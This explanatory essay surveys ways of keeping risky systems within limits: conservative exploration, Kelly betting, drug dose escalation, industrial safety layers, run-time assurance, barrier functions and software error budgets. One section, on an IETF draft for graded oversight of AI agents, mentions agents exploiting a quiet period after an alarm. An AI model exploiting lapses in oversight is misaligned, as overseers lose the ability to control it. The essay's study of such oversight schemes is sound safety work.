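If the usual page earns 0.5 per round, each round on it adds 0.05 to the budget, so 100 rounds add 5. A round on a new page that earns nothing uses 0.45 of the budget, so the company can run 11 such rounds. After 111 rounds it has earned 50, just above the required 49.95, and a twelfth failure would take it below the floor.

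The company doesn't know what a new page will earn, so the algorithm, Conservative UCB, estimates a range for each page. Every round, it picks the page with the highest plausible payoff and calculates what the budget would be if that page and all earlier experiments had paid the lowest plausible amount. If the result is zero or more, it tries the page. Otherwise it uses the usual one. An untried page counts as earning nothing, so the first experiment comes in the tenth round, after nine ordinary rounds have added 0.45 to the budget. With high probability, the ranges contain the true average payoffs in all rounds at once, so the algorithm can safely check the budget every round.

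Wu and colleagues prove that Conservative UCB adds only a fixed amount to the reward lost while learning, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic term, whereas the simpler plan of building up a large reserve and then experimenting freely multiplies the loss. The fixed amount is inversely proportional to the allowance, so it doubles if a company tolerates a 5 percent loss instead of 10 percent. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better than Conservative UCB in the worst case.

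The guarantee covers expected earnings, so bad luck can still push actual revenue below the floor. Banked budget also never expires, so after 10,000 ordinary rounds the company could run 1,111 worthless experiments in a row. A token bucket with a fixed capacity would prevent this. When actions affect later situations, returning to the baseline may not add to the budget right away, according to *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). For example, a robot that has left its familiar area during an experiment may have to return there before its usual routine earns anything.

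A bigger limitation is that gains can offset losses only if both are of the same kind. A thousand safe flights don't make up for a crash, for example, the way good days of sales can make up for a bad one.

### Why overconfidence costs more than caution

A trading program's gains and losses compound, which changes how large its bets should be. Consider a bet that pays even money and wins 55 percent of the time. The edge is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, here 10 percent. If the program bets a fraction *f* of its money each time, the average growth rate per bet is

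growth = 0.55 × ln(1 + f) + 0.45 × ln(1 − f)

This is highest when *f* equals the edge, which is the Kelly rule, after John Kelly of Bell Labs, who published it in 1956. The table shows what one dollar becomes after 1,000 bets, of which 550 win.

| Fraction bet each time | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars after 1,000 bets | 43 | 150 | 42 | 0.87 | 0.0000001 |

A program that estimates its edge at half the true value bets 5 percent and still gets three-quarters of the maximum growth rate. One that estimates its edge at twice the true value bets 20 percent and ends up roughly where it started, even though every bet was in its favour. This is because, for small edges, growth plotted against bet size is approximately a parabola that starts at zero, peaks at the Kelly fraction and returns to zero at twice that fraction. Underestimating the edge therefore reduces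 growth to zero at worst, but overestimating it by more than a factor of two loses money, with no limit to how fast.

Short records make such overestimates likely. After 100 bets, the standard error of the estimated edge is about 10 percentage points, as large as the edge, and reducing it to one point takes 10,000 bets. Many gamblers and investors therefore bet half the Kelly fraction or less, and a program could start even lower and raise its bets as its record grows. Kelly betting suits money because later gains can make up for losses, but it gives no guidance on harms that nothing can make up for later.

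### Raising the dose

So far, each new stage has meant more actions of the same kind. In a first-in-human drug trial, each new stage is a higher dose, so volunteers' tolerance of the last dose is much weaker evidence that the next one is safe.

Before testing a new drug in people, investigators use animal studies and tests on human tissue to estimate the highest dose that causes no observed harm and the lowest that should have any biological effect. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) tells them to start healthy volunteers below the dose at which they expect the drug to be active, unless they have strong reasons not to. They also apply a safety factor that reflects, among other things, how novel the drug is and how well the animals represent people. A small group receives the starting dose, and if all goes well, another group receives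 a higher one. The guideline calls for a limit on the size of each increase, and the increases should take account of how steeply effects rise with the dose, how uncertain that relationship is, and how reliably staff can detect harm before it becomes irreversible.

The TGN1412 trial in London followed much of this pattern. It planned four doses with eight volunteers at each, six on the drug and two on a placebo, and at least 14 days of observation before each increase. Within a cohort, however, staff dosed a new volunteer every ten minutes. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) gives the times on 13 March 2006:

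| Time | 08:00 | 08:10 | 08:20 | 08:30 | 08:40 | 08:50 | 09:00 | 09:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given | drug | placebo | drug | drug | drug | drug | drug | placebo |
| Total started on the drug | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that five of the six men given the drug developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after the infusion, typically after 60. The first man's headache therefore cannot have started before 08:50. By then, four men had received the drug and staff were starting the fifth man's infusion. If the first man's headache began after the typical 60 minutes, staff were already starting the sixth.

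All six men became critically ill within 12 to 16 hours, with failing lungs and kidneys, and all survived. Each had back pain within 95 minutes of the infusion. If staff had waited two hours between doses and stopped at the first symptoms, only one man would have received the drug. Blood tests could not have given an earlier warning, because a laboratory elsewhere analysed the samples eight hours after the infusion.

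The trial's organisers had considered the possibility of such a reaction, a sudden release of immune signalling molecules. An expert response submitted to the ethics committee rated the risk as low but not zero. But according to the Royal Statistical Society, neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the committee questioned the short intervals. Britain's medicines regulator later found that staff had followed the approved plan and that the drug had been made properly, so the fault lay in the plan.

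An expert group appointed by the British government and led by Gordon Duff reported in December 2006. For trials of this type, it recommended giving the first dose to only one person and waiting long enough for reactions to develop, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. The Royal Statistical Society wanted every protocol to justify the interval between volunteers and state how long laboratory results would take.

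The Society worked out how much waiting between doses would lengthen a trial with six people on the drug and six on a placebo. Dosing all twelve one at a time in random order requires 11 intervals, or 22 hours if each interval is two hours. Dosing them in pairs, one on the drug and one on the placebo, requires five intervals, or 10 hours. By comparison, the TGN1412 doses took 70 minutes.

The European Medicines Agency's 2017 guideline made it normal practice to dose one volunteer first in every cohort, not just the initial one. Staff review that person's data before they dose the others. Dosing stops after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after two severe but non-serious reactions in the same cohort. Investigators may not repeat a dose that triggered a rule for stopping dose increases.

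### Cutting quickly and restoring slowly

Under the guideline, stopping requires much less evidence than continuing, and the TGN1412 results show why. All six men on the drug reacted, and neither of the two on the placebo did. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.036 for these results, which is only modest evidence. Yet nobody doubted that the drug caused the reactions, because such reactions almost never happen on a placebo and these came so soon after the infusions. A rule that required statistical significance before stopping would have allowed staff to keep dosing well after any doctor would have stopped.

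*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes a similar asymmetry for AI agents. It is an individual draft submitted in August 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not adopted or endorsed the draft, which expires in February 2027 unless its author renews it.

The draft sets several levels of oversight for an agent's actions. At the loosest level the agent acts alone, at the next it drafts an action for a person to confirm, and at the strictest it waits for a person's authorisation. A single failed check immediately tightens oversight by one level. Oversight loosens by one level only after the pass rate has stayed above a threshold for a set number of evaluation cycles. Zagarella reasons that missing a safety problem is worse than some unnecessary supervision. The slow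 recovery also gives agents less chance to exploit the quiet period after an alarm.

The draft lets the user choose the length of the recovery period, which affects how likely an agent is to regain a level. In a simplified version of the rule, an agent drops a level after one mistake and regains a level after *w* correct actions in a row. An agent with error rate *p* then has a (1 − p)^w chance of moving up before it next moves down.

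| Agent's error rate | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of moving up, w = 69 | 93% | 50% | 12% |
| Chance of moving up, w = 300 | 74% | 5% | 0.01% |

The chances are equal when *w* is about 0.69/*p*. With a run of 69, an agent that errs once in 100 actions moves between the levels and spends much of its time with more freedom than it deserves. With a run of 300, the length suggested by the rule of three, that agent almost always stays at the strictest level, but a good agent also takes longer to recover from a mistake. False alarms have the same effect as real mistakes, so a checker that wrongly fails 1 percent of correct actions would keep even a perfect agent at the strictest level most of the time.

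The draft also gives two different triggers for tightening. One passage requires it after any single failure, while another requires it when the recent pass rate falls below a lower threshold. If that threshold were 95 percent, one failure in 100 checks would trigger the first rule but not the second. The single-failure rule is closer to medical practice, where one serious reaction stops a drug trial. It is still milder, because an agent at the loosest level would have to fail twice before it needed a person's authorisation.

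## How do industrial plants and vehicles stay inside their operating limits?

Engineers can often calculate the pressure that bursts a vessel or the load that breaks a tail fin, whereas drug investigators raise the dose without knowing exactly where harm begins. Once engineers know a system's operating limits, they can let it act freely when it is far from them, slow it down as the margin shrinks, and take over at the last safe moment.

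### Layers of protection

A distillation column is a tall heated vessel that separates liquids by boiling them, and it can burst if the pressure inside rises too far. A plant can protect one with four layers:

1. Ordinary control: a controller adjusts a valve to hold the pressure on target. Engineers often cap how fast it may move the valve or change the target, so that one bad reading can't jolt the process.
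2. An alarm: if the pressure leaves its normal range, an operator steps in.
3. Automatic shutdown: separate sensors and logic cut off the heat.
4. Physical relief: the pressure itself pushes open a spring-loaded valve, which needs no power or software.

Purdue University's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) Participant Training* describes an example column whose shutdown layer has three pressure sensors and acts when any two agree. One broken sensor can't prevent a shutdown or cause a false one.

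Under the training material's strict rules, a layer must target the specific hazard, work independently of the original fault and the other layers, cut the risk at least tenfold, and leave records that people can check. Staff training and maintenance don't count. An operator counts only once, and only if someone always staffs the alarm and has about 20 minutes to respond.

### Accidents per year as a risk budget

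Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) treats the tolerable frequency of an accident as a budget and checks whether a plant's layers of protection keep the expected frequency within it. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the method spread after a 1997 conference on chemical process safety, which led to a book in 2001. Purdue University uses a target of one accident in 100,000 years (10⁻⁵ a year) where one person could die, and one in a million years (10⁻⁶ a year) where several could.

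Suppose that the column's pressure controller fails once in ten years:

| | Chance of failure | Accidents per year if nothing else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Controller fails | once in 10 years | 10⁻¹ |
| Operator fails to respond | 1 in 10 | 10⁻² |
| Relief valve fails to open | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Target | | 10⁻⁵ |

The plant's risk is ten times its budget, so it needs one more layer that fails at most 10 percent of the time. The lowest standard grade of automatic shutdown is enough, because it fails between 1 and 10 percent of the time.

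If the pressure can reach a dangerous level in five minutes, the operator's response no longer counts as a safeguard. The frequency then rises to 10⁻³, and the shutdown must fail no more than one time in a hundred. The column in Purdue University's example needs this stricter shutdown because the operator is not counted as a safeguard there.

Multiplying the chances of failure is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the automatic shutdown read the same sensor, and faults in this sensor cause half of each layer's failures. The chance that both layers fail is then about 5 percent instead of 1 percent, and the column bursts about five times as often as the target allows.

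The budget also covers only one hazard. A plant with 50 hazards, each exactly on a target of one fatal accident in 100,000 years, would have a fatal accident about once every 2,000 years on average. Because LOPA's inputs are rounded to powers of ten, it is better for deciding how many layers of protection a hazard needs than for predicting how often the accident will happen.

### A rudder limit that shrinks with airspeed

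A column's bursting pressure stays roughly constant, but the safe range of an aircraft's rudder changes with speed. The faster an airliner flies, the more force a given rudder angle puts on the tail fin. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the Airbus A300-600 deals with this. A rudder travel limiter reduces how far the pilot can push the pedals as airspeed rises. The NTSB gives these limits:

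| Airspeed (knots) | 165 or less | 220 | 250 | 270 | 310 | 350 | 395 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest rudder angle | 30° | 14.5° | 9.3° | 7° | 5° | 4° | 3.5° |
| Angle × airspeed² (165 knots = 100) | 100 | 86 | 71 | 62 | 59 | 60 | 67 |

The last row is a rough measure of the sideways force. If the designers had wanted to hold that force constant, they could have allowed about 5° at 395 knots instead of 3.5°.

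The rudder limiter can move at most about 0.68° per second, so between 165 and 220 knots it can keep up only while the aircraft gains no more than 2.4 knots per second. In May 1997, American Airlines flight 903 stalled near West Palm Beach, and during the upset its airspeed rose from 190 to 220 knots in three seconds. The permitted rudder angle should have fallen from about 23° to 14.5°, but the limiter could reduce it by only 2° in that time. The pilots' hard pressure on the pedals slowed the limiter further. Over about 20 seconds, the rudder exceeded its limit four times, twice by about 8° and twice by about 5°.

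The NTSB asked the US aviation regulator to require a rudder limiter that could keep up with rapid changes in airspeed and would not slow down when a pilot pressed the pedals. Even a perfect limiter only limits the size of each rudder movement. It does not prevent a rapid series of movements, which was a factor in the 2001 crash of American Airlines flight 587.

### A simple controller that can take over

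The rudder limiter restricts the pilot but does not fly the aircraft. Run-time assurance goes further. It checks the main controller's commands during operation and replaces any that would lead to danger. Its best-known form, the Simplex design, has a main controller, a backup and a monitor. The main controller normally runs the system, and can be a person or a program too complex to verify. The backup is a simple controller that engineers have verified. The monitor switches control to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe.

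The hard part is deciding when to switch to the backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't yet broken the rule against hitting things, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor must therefore keep the car within the smaller set of states from which the backup can still stop it in time. The monitor can compute this set in advance or, for complicated systems, repeatedly simulate what the backup would do from the present state.

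The US Air Force has used such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16 fighters since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and levelled the aircraft off less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

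The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, and pilots can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off, which would remove all protection. To find out how late the system could begin a recovery, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and recover when they became uncomfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

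Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to ground collisions and estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. The Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

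Engineers can change the main controller of a Simplex system without verifying the system again, which suits software that changes often. They normally have to verify the backup controller in advance, but Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace this proof, so even a neural network can act as the backup. In one case study, their method prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands. Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller when they use run-time assurance.

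### A speed limit towards the boundary

A Simplex monitor leaves the main controller alone until the last moment and then overrules it completely. A control barrier function restricts it gradually. Let *h* be the margin, which is positive inside the operating envelope and zero at its edge. In its simplest form, the rule is

dh/dt ≥ −γ · h

This means the margin may shrink no faster than γ times its current size. The speed limit towards the boundary therefore falls to zero at the boundary. Movement away from the boundary is unrestricted.

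Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the method of keeping a system inside a safe region to the mathematician Nagumo. He showed in the 1940s that a system stays inside a region if its margin never shrinks at the edge. Some later methods forbade the margin to shrink anywhere, which is safe but far too strict, since a car could never drive towards anything. The modern rule limits how fast the margin may shrink, and the limit tightens as the system nears the edge. Ames and colleagues prove that a system that obeys this rule never leaves the region, and that it returns if noise or a modelling error pushes it out. In practice, a filter picks the permitted command closest to the main controller's original command.

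Suppose that an automated vehicle is 20 metres from a line it must not cross, and that γ is 0.5 per second:

1. With perfect information, it may drive at 0.5 × 20 = 10 metres per second. If it keeps to the limit, its margin and speed both halve every 1.4 seconds, so it never reaches the line.
2. If its distance sensor can be wrong by 4 metres, the true margin may be only 16 metres. The limit falls to 0.5 × 16 = 8 metres per second.
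3. If commands also take one second to have an effect, the vehicle uses up another *v* metres of margin in that second, where *v* is its speed. The limit is now v = 0.5 × (16 − v), which gives about 5.3 metres per second.

In general,

speed limit = γ × (measured margin − sensor error) / (1 + γ × delay)

Poor measurement and slow response have together nearly halved the permitted speed, although the vehicle and the line are where they were.

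Even with a perfect sensor, ignoring the delay would be dangerous. If the vehicle always sets its speed, in metres per second, to half the margin it had one second earlier, in metres, its margin follows the same equation as the tank with delayed cooling. The gain times delay is 0.5, which is above the 0.37 at which overshooting begins. The vehicle travels at 10 metres per second for the first second and crosses the line after 2.7 seconds, still moving at 2 metres per second.

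*Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) gives a similar result for a simulated car that follows another with a one-second delay. A controller that ignored the delay broke the safe distance even when the car in front held a constant speed. The paper's solution uses the commands already sent to predict where the car will be when the next one takes effect. The controller can't predict what the driver in front will do in that second, so it allows for hard braking and keeps slightly more distance than it turns out to need. In another cruise-control simulation, *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) found that a car using prediction braked in the same pattern as a car with no delay, but shifted in time. *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control* (Molnar, Alan and colleagues, 2022) also allows for errors in the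 model of an automated truck.

The brakes must also be strong enough to follow the limit. A vehicle that follows it slows at γ times its speed, so at 10 metres per second it needs 5 metres per second squared, which is firm braking. With a margin of 40 metres, the rule would allow twice the speed and require twice the braking, more than ordinary tyres can deliver even on a dry road. Designers then have to choose a smaller γ or cap the speed another way.

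### Testing the method on a fighter jet

In September 2024, a team tested barrier functions on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified to try out new flight software. In 14 tests over five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues believe this was the first use of the method on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026).

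The system repeatedly predicted the path the aircraft would take if it immediately began a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn. The margin was the closest the predicted path came to breaking a limit. The system then blended the pilot's command with the backup's. The pilot had full control far from a limit, and the backup's share rose towards 100 percent as the margin fell to zero.

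The aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet and never left its permitted airspace, but it slightly exceeded the 4 g limit. The system had capped the command at 4 g, but the real controls overshot because they were more complex than the model. Singletary and colleagues suggest using a better model or adding a margin.

When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. Giving the backup a larger share would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. The system also stepped in earlier than necessary near the floor. Still, a pilot trying to break the limits is a harder test than normal flying. Singletary runs a company that is turning this research into products, so independent tests would be valuable.

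### Learned controllers

All these methods need a known boundary, a model of how the system moves, and a safe fallback. An F-16 has all three because its boundary can be set as an altitude, engineers have studied how it flies, and a level turn is safe in open sky. A kitchen robot that works from camera images and spoken instructions may have none of them. Yet such robots need outside limits more, because nobody can fully verify a realistic learned controller, so *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as the layer that protects them during operation.

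Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested a barrier filter on a real robot arm. Two vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements, had to put a sponge in a basket and close a drawer. An obstacle blocked the direct path every time. The filter used a camera and an image-recognition model to find the obstacle, drew an ellipsoid around it and another around the robot's hand, and changed any movement that would make the two ellipsoids meet.

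The table shows the share of 20 attempts in which the robot finished the task without a collision. "Ordinary" training used demonstrations of the direct path. "Varied" training added curved and offset paths with no obstacle, and "avoidance" training added different paths around an obstacle. Each type of training used the same number of demonstrations.

| Model and task | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, filter | Varied, filter | Avoidance, filter |
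|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The filter kept robots with ordinary training from ever hitting the obstacle, which they did every time without it. But they usually failed the task, because the filter pushed the arm into positions that their training had not covered. An operator whose robot fails 19 times in 20 will be tempted to switch the filter off. Training on more varied movements solved most of this problem without weakening the filter.

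The filter was still needed after varied training. Without the filter, π0.5 avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80 percent of attempts after varied training and 65 percent after avoidance training. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50 and 35 percent.

The 240 filtered attempts in the table included no collisions, which by the rule of three puts the collision rate below about 1.25 percent for obstacles like these. That is good evidence for a tabletop arm, but a machine that could kill someone would need far more. The filter also protected only the hand, and only against obstacles the image-recognition model had found.

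A simpler fallback is to brake along the planned path, as Römer and colleagues proposed in 2025. This keeps the robot in familiar positions, but Huang and colleagues point out that it can't get the robot around an obstacle blocking the path.

Many household rules concern something other than distance, and some barrier filters already enforce rules about meaning as well as collisions, according to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026). *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that also lets a person state the rule in ordinary language. One learned component estimates whether the robot's next action would break the rule, and if so, another learned component takes over and tries to keep the robot safe. This suits rules that nobody can write as an equation, but the learned boundary and the learned fallback can each be wrong in situations unlike their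 training. The filter therefore lacks the guarantee that a known boundary and a verified backup would give.

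## How do error budgets control the pace of change in software services?

Some of a website's requests fail every day, and the people who run it have to decide how many failures are too many, because a website has no physical limit like the pressure at which a distillation column bursts. Google's engineers based an error budget on that decision. Developers may keep releasing new versions while a service fails less than its target allows. Once it has failed more than that, they stop releasing until it recovers. Google calls the wider practice site reliability engineering and has described it in several handbooks.

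### How much failure a target allows

A service level objective (SLO) is a target for how reliable a service should be, usually the share of requests that must succeed. The error budget is the rest:

error budget = 100% − target

A target of 99.9 percent leaves an error budget of 0.1 percent. Four weeks contain 40,320 minutes, so the service can be down completely for about 40 of them, or fail one request in ten for almost seven hours. Google's *Implementing SLOs* counts requests instead of minutes. A service that receives 3 million requests in four weeks may fail 3,000 of them, and an outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half the budget.

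| Target | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total outage allowed in four weeks | 6.7 hours | 40 minutes | 4 minutes | 24 seconds |

Google advises against a reliability target of 100 percent. Each extra nine of reliability costs more than the last, and users benefit less from it because they reach the service through other systems that also fail. A 100 percent target would also rule out changes to the service, since changes cause roughly 70 percent of outages, according to *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018).

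An error budget counts failures but limits releases, unlike the refund agent's token bucket, which both counts and limits refunds. The budget can therefore prevent only the failures that releases cause. Even a freeze with no exceptions would leave the other 30 percent.

### Burn rate

Engineers also watch how fast the service is using its error budget, because waiting until the budget is gone is too late. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the error rate the target allows. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly as long as the period it covers.

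Google's *Alerting on SLOs* suggests calling an engineer when the burn rate over the past hour exceeds 14.4. The number comes from a 30-day budget:

1. Thirty days are 720 hours, so a burn rate of 1 uses 1/720 of the budget per hour.
2. Two percent of the budget is 14.4 of those 720 parts.
3. A service that uses 2 percent in one hour therefore has a burn rate of 14.4. With a 99.9 percent target, 1.44 percent of its requests are failing.

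At that rate the whole budget lasts 50 hours. Google combines this alert with two slower ones:

| Budget used | Burn rate | Time until the budget is gone | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in 1 hour | 14.4 | 50 hours | Call an engineer now |
| 5% in 6 hours | 6 | 5 days | Call an engineer now |
| 10% in 3 days | 1 | 30 days | File a ticket for a working day |

A service needs more than one alert threshold, for much the same reason that the refund agent needed two buckets. If the only alert is set at a burn rate of 36, a steady rate of 35 empties the budget in under 21 hours without triggering the alert. In a total outage, the burn rate is 1,000, so the one-hour average passes 14.4 within a minute, and engineers have about 42 minutes left before the budget runs out.

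### What stops when the budget runs out

Thurgood's policy is for an imaginary mobile game. If the game has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks, the team must "halt all changes and releases" until the game is back within its target. The policy exempts security fixes and P0 issues, which are bugs so serious that engineers drop everything else to fix them. An emergency fix can also go wrong, but forbidding it would leave a known fault in place.

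The freeze applies whoever caused the failures, and Thurgood says it is not a punishment. The cause affects only what developers do during the freeze. If their own bug used up the budget, they must work on reliability. If a company-wide network problem did, they may keep building features but can't release them yet. Any single incident that uses more than 20 percent of the budget (about eight minutes of total outage) requires a written investigation and at least one top-priority repair. The chief technology officer settles disputes.

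### Releasing to a few users first

The freeze limits how often a team changes the service, while a canary release limits the action scale, or how much one change can break. In a canary release, the team sends a small part of the traffic to the new version and expands the rollout only if that version does no worse than the old one.

In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty new version fails 20 percent of its requests. If it served all the traffic, it would have a burn rate of 200 against a 99.9 percent target and use up a 30-day error budget in 3.6 hours. If it serves only 5 percent of the traffic, the overall error rate is 1 percent and the budget lasts three days. The team has to compare the new version directly with the old one, because the new version's errors barely show in the overall rate.

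Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* requires every non-emergency rollout, including configuration changes, to proceed in stages, preferably in different parts of the world. If something unexpected happens, engineers reverse the change before looking for the cause. A change that skips the stages can break every region at once, as one did in the Google Cloud outage of June 2025.

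A small canary protects users but produces evidence slowly. By the rule of three, a team needs 3,000 requests without a failure to show that a version fails less than 0.1 percent of the time. A service with a million requests in four weeks sends about 1,800 a day to a 5 percent canary, so collecting 3,000 takes about 40 hours. Thurgood's imaginary game releases new server code every day. Its canary would reveal a 20 percent failure rate within an hour, but a version that fails 0.3 percent of requests could easily reach all users and then use up the error budget.

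Canaries also miss faults that appear only under heavy load if the team tests when traffic is low. Adding more measurements catches more faults but raises more false alarms, and Google warns that operators may then ignore the canary or switch it off. F-16 pilots might do the same with a ground-avoidance system that intervenes too often.

### Amazon, February 2017: too many servers at once

Routine maintenance can do as much damage as a bad release. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) describes an incident on 28 February 2017, when engineers at S3, Amazon's cloud storage service, were investigating why its billing system was slow. At 9:37 that morning, an authorised engineer following an established procedure ran a command to remove a few servers from a subsystem that billing used. One of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed more servers than the engineer intended.

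Those servers supported two other subsystems. The index held the location of every object stored in the region, and S3 needed it for every read, write and deletion. The placement subsystem found room for new objects and depended on the index. Both had lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, and S3 could not serve requests during the restart. AWS had not fully restarted either subsystem in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown massively since then, so the restart and its safety checks took longer than expected.

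Reads and deletions began to work again at 12:26, and S3 was back to normal at 1:54. Customers had been unable to read their data for 169 minutes, more than four times the outage that a 99.9 percent target allows in four weeks. Other Amazon services that relied on S3 failed too. AWS couldn't update the individual entries on its public status page until 11:37 because the update tool depended on S3.

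AWS concluded that its tool had "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly". It slowed the tool down and blocked any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. It also began checking its other tools for similar safeguards and brought forward work on splitting the index into smaller parts that recover faster.

The slower pace and the minimum each make up for a weakness in the other. Suppose a subsystem has 1,000 servers and needs 700. If the tool removes one a minute, staff have five hours to notice a wrong command before the subsystem drops below 700, but that only helps if someone is watching. The minimum works even if nobody is, but without the slower pace, the tool could still remove 300 servers at once. An error budget would have made no difference here, because the command would have removed the same servers even if S3 had spent none of its budget.

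### Amazon, October 2025: large actions on weak evidence

In October 2025, automatic systems in the same Northern Virginia region took working capacity out of service because their health checks were unreliable. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the trouble to 11:48 in the evening of 19 October. DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend, vanished from the directory that translates internet names into addresses. Several copies of one program kept that directory up to date, and two of them collided:

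1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, a second copy applied a much newer plan.
3. The first copy, relying on a check that was now out of date, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second copy's clean-up routine deleted the old plan, which left DynamoDB with no addresses at all.

The automation couldn't repair this, but engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. By then, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had a backlog. It had to renew contact with a huge number of servers, and the attempts took so long that they expired before finishing. Engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 and restarted parts of the system, which recovered by 5:28. The next system in line, which gives newly started virtual servers their network settings, then fell behind as well.

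That delay caused working equipment to fail health checks. A load balancer spreads traffic over many servers, and a separate system tests them and takes any that fail out of service. That morning, the checking system was bringing new servers into service before their network settings had arrived. Healthy equipment alternately failed and passed the checks, so it kept leaving and re-entering service. This switching overloaded the checking system and delayed its checks, which triggered automatic failover. Failover takes capacity in an entire zone (one or more data centres) out of service. Where the remaining capacity was too small for the traffic, customers' connections failed.

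AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36, engineers switched off automatic failover, the healthy capacity came back, and the connection errors stopped. They switched failover back on at 2:09 in the afternoon.

A failed health check is normally strong evidence that a server is dead. Suppose that one server in 1,000 is dead and that a healthy one fails one check in 100,000. A failed check then means a dead server 99 percent of the time. If late network settings make healthy servers fail one check in five, that figure drops to 0.5 percent. The automation kept removing capacity as if a failed check were still strong evidence. Servers that failed one check and passed the next were a warning sign, because a dead server would have kept failing.

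AWS announced that it was adding a "velocity control mechanism" to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. The limit reduces the harm from a wrong check, though it doesn't make the checks more accurate. The drawback is that when a zone really does fail, some traffic will go to dead servers for longer. That is often less harmful, because a dead server fails only the connections it receives, while removing too many healthy servers can overload all the rest. The limit applies to each load balancer separately, so a faulty checker could still remove a little capacity from thousands of them at once.

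*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) describes a comparable failure at Google in 2021. An automatic system cut the computing quotas of services that seemed to use less than their share. It received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and calculated a new quota below what the service needed. The system held the cut for several weeks so that somebody could object, but a delay is a safeguard only if someone is watching, and nobody had arranged for the system to notify anyone. The cut took effect and caused a significant outage.

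### Do teams really freeze releases?

There is only limited public evidence that teams stop releasing when their error budget runs out. *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) surveyed 572 professionals, of whom 46 percent used reliability targets. About 90 percent of those who used targets and answered the question took some action after a miss. The most common response, at 73 percent, was internal action without discipline, which could mean anything from a meeting to a full release freeze. Only 12 percent reviewed their targets after overspending an error budget. The survey is more than six years old and relies on what people said about their own employers.

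There is clearer evidence of how companies use canary releases than of how they apply written freeze policies, which describe only what a team has promised to do. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that CloudKitchens puts over 80 percent of its service releases through a canary release, though this figure is self-reported and covers only one company.

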